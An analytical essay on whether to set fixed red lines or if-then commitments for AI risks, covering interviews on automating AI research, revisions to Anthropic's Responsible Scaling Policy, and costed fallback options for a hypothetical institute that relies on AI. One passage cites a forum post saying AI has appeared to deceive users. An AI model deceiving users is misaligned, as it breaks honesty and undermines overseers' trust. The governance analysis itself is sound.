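For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Most considered automated AI research a serious risk. They disagreed about whether governments or developers should set red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response if AI crosses them.

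The main difficulty is that, as one forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway AI progress. Anyone can check whether AI has reached a particular benchmark score, but AI might reach it harmlessly or become dangerous without reaching it. A line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern, but people will argue about whether AI has crossed it.

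Other researchers raised practical objections. One at an AI company thought it would be a nightmare to verify that everyone was complying. Another said that a line could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A third expected that AI might reach some thresholds without much happening, so a ban would have given up the benefits of further progress for nothing. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. But one former company researcher, who compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor", also called it the most trustworthy.

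The interviews are useful for their arguments but can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews also took place before the sharp rise in automation that Anthropic reported for 2026.

The objection about concreteness is a good one for some dependence thresholds. Park and colleagues suggest deciding how capable AI may become in a field before measures to preserve human skills are mandatory. Such a rule would treat a laboratory whose staff practise every week the same as one whose skilled staff have all left. The objection is much weaker against the limit of 100 missed results, which is set in terms of the harm itself, but the institute has to run an exercise every quarter to know whether it is within that limit.

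One reason to commit in advance is cost. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator could name a capability that would trigger extra safeguards, and so avoid imposing difficult and costly measures on models that lack it. Similarly, the institute does not have to pay for spare analysts until its readings approach the limit.

A commitment can also keep people from gradually accepting what they would once have refused. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists AI behaviors that people in 2020 might have agreed should pause AI development, such as appearing to deceive users. It argues that AI has since done or nearly done everything on the list. The author wrote the list with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what people would have agreed to. But the institute's managers could easily drift in the same way. As hospitals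 send more samples, withdrawing the AI would do more harm, so managers who wait to set a limit until they need one will have more reason to make it lenient.

But a company that sets its own limit can usually change it. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in 2023. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version in February, after learning "a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after that announcement. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February update, predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from what had looked like hard commitments, and says that the company had always been able to revise them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance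 research organisation, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

A fixed threshold is easier to defend for dependence than for AI research automation, because it can trigger something much milder than a ban. If its limit proves too strict, the institute will have trained a few analysts it did not need. It could review the limit every year to correct such mistakes, and require the hospitals' written agreement to any change so that managers cannot quietly relax the limit.

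### Comparing the responses

Suppose the institute's fourth-quarter result stands, and the university laboratory has spare analysts but no agreement to help. The institute could respond in several ways, with these illustrative costs.

| Response | Cost each year | What it preserves | Results missed if all AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Nothing | 720 |
| Each analyst works four hours a week without AI | Up to $115,000 | The ability to analyse 220 samples a week | 720 |
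| Three more analysts who can work without AI | $360,000 | The full service from the first day | 0 |
| A documented and rehearsed fallback at the university | $80,000 | The full service after a week | 60 |
| A limit of 228 urgent samples a week | About 2,700 results refused | The ability to keep nearly all its promises | 96 |

Practice does not reduce the 720 missed results, because these analysts have not lost any ability. It can still be worth paying for, because the university fallback covers only 60 samples and the institute's own staff must analyse the other 220.

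Nobody knows how much practice would be enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations, raising the required share of unaided work from 10% to 30% brought growing gains in capability, but the step from 30% to 40% added slightly less than the previous one. Park and colleagues estimate that working without AI lowers a day's productivity by about 20%, so one such day in a five-day week would reduce weekly output by about 4%. If AI doubles an organisation's output, the reduction would be 10%.

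A fallback that is only documented would cost less than the one in the table, but the institute could not rely on it. Shelby argues that a documented fallback is a control only if the firm also staffs it, keeps those people competent and rehearses it often enough. The $80,000 therefore includes two rehearsals a year.

To compare the fallback with hiring, suppose the institute expects to lose all AI for 12 weeks once in ten years, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the finding is a false alarm. If the outage happened and the finding was correct, the fallback would save 660 results. That averages 33 a year, at about $2,400 each. Three more analysts would save an average of 36 a year at $10,000 each. Hiring them would therefore cost $280,000 more a year to save three extra results, unless they also did other useful work while the AI was running. The fallback combined with regular practice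 looks like the best choice.

Slowing adoption by permanently limiting samples is the worst choice here, even if the alarm is true. The institute would refuse about 2,700 results every year to avoid losing 624 in a rare withdrawal. If one result in 50 prevents a serious complication, about 54 patients a year would suffer a complication that the institute could have prevented. If the alarm is false, those patients would gain nothing in return, and the institute's accounts would not list their complications as a result of the limit.

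Slower adoption makes more sense when losing a service is worse than never having had it. Suppose the hospitals had closed their own laboratories because the institute was faster. If the AI were then withdrawn, patients would be worse off than before it was introduced. The institute could ask the hospitals to keep their laboratories open, or delay its growth until it had trained more analysts. Staying at 245 samples a week for 12 weeks before moving to 280 would mean giving up 420 results once, rather than 2,700 every year.
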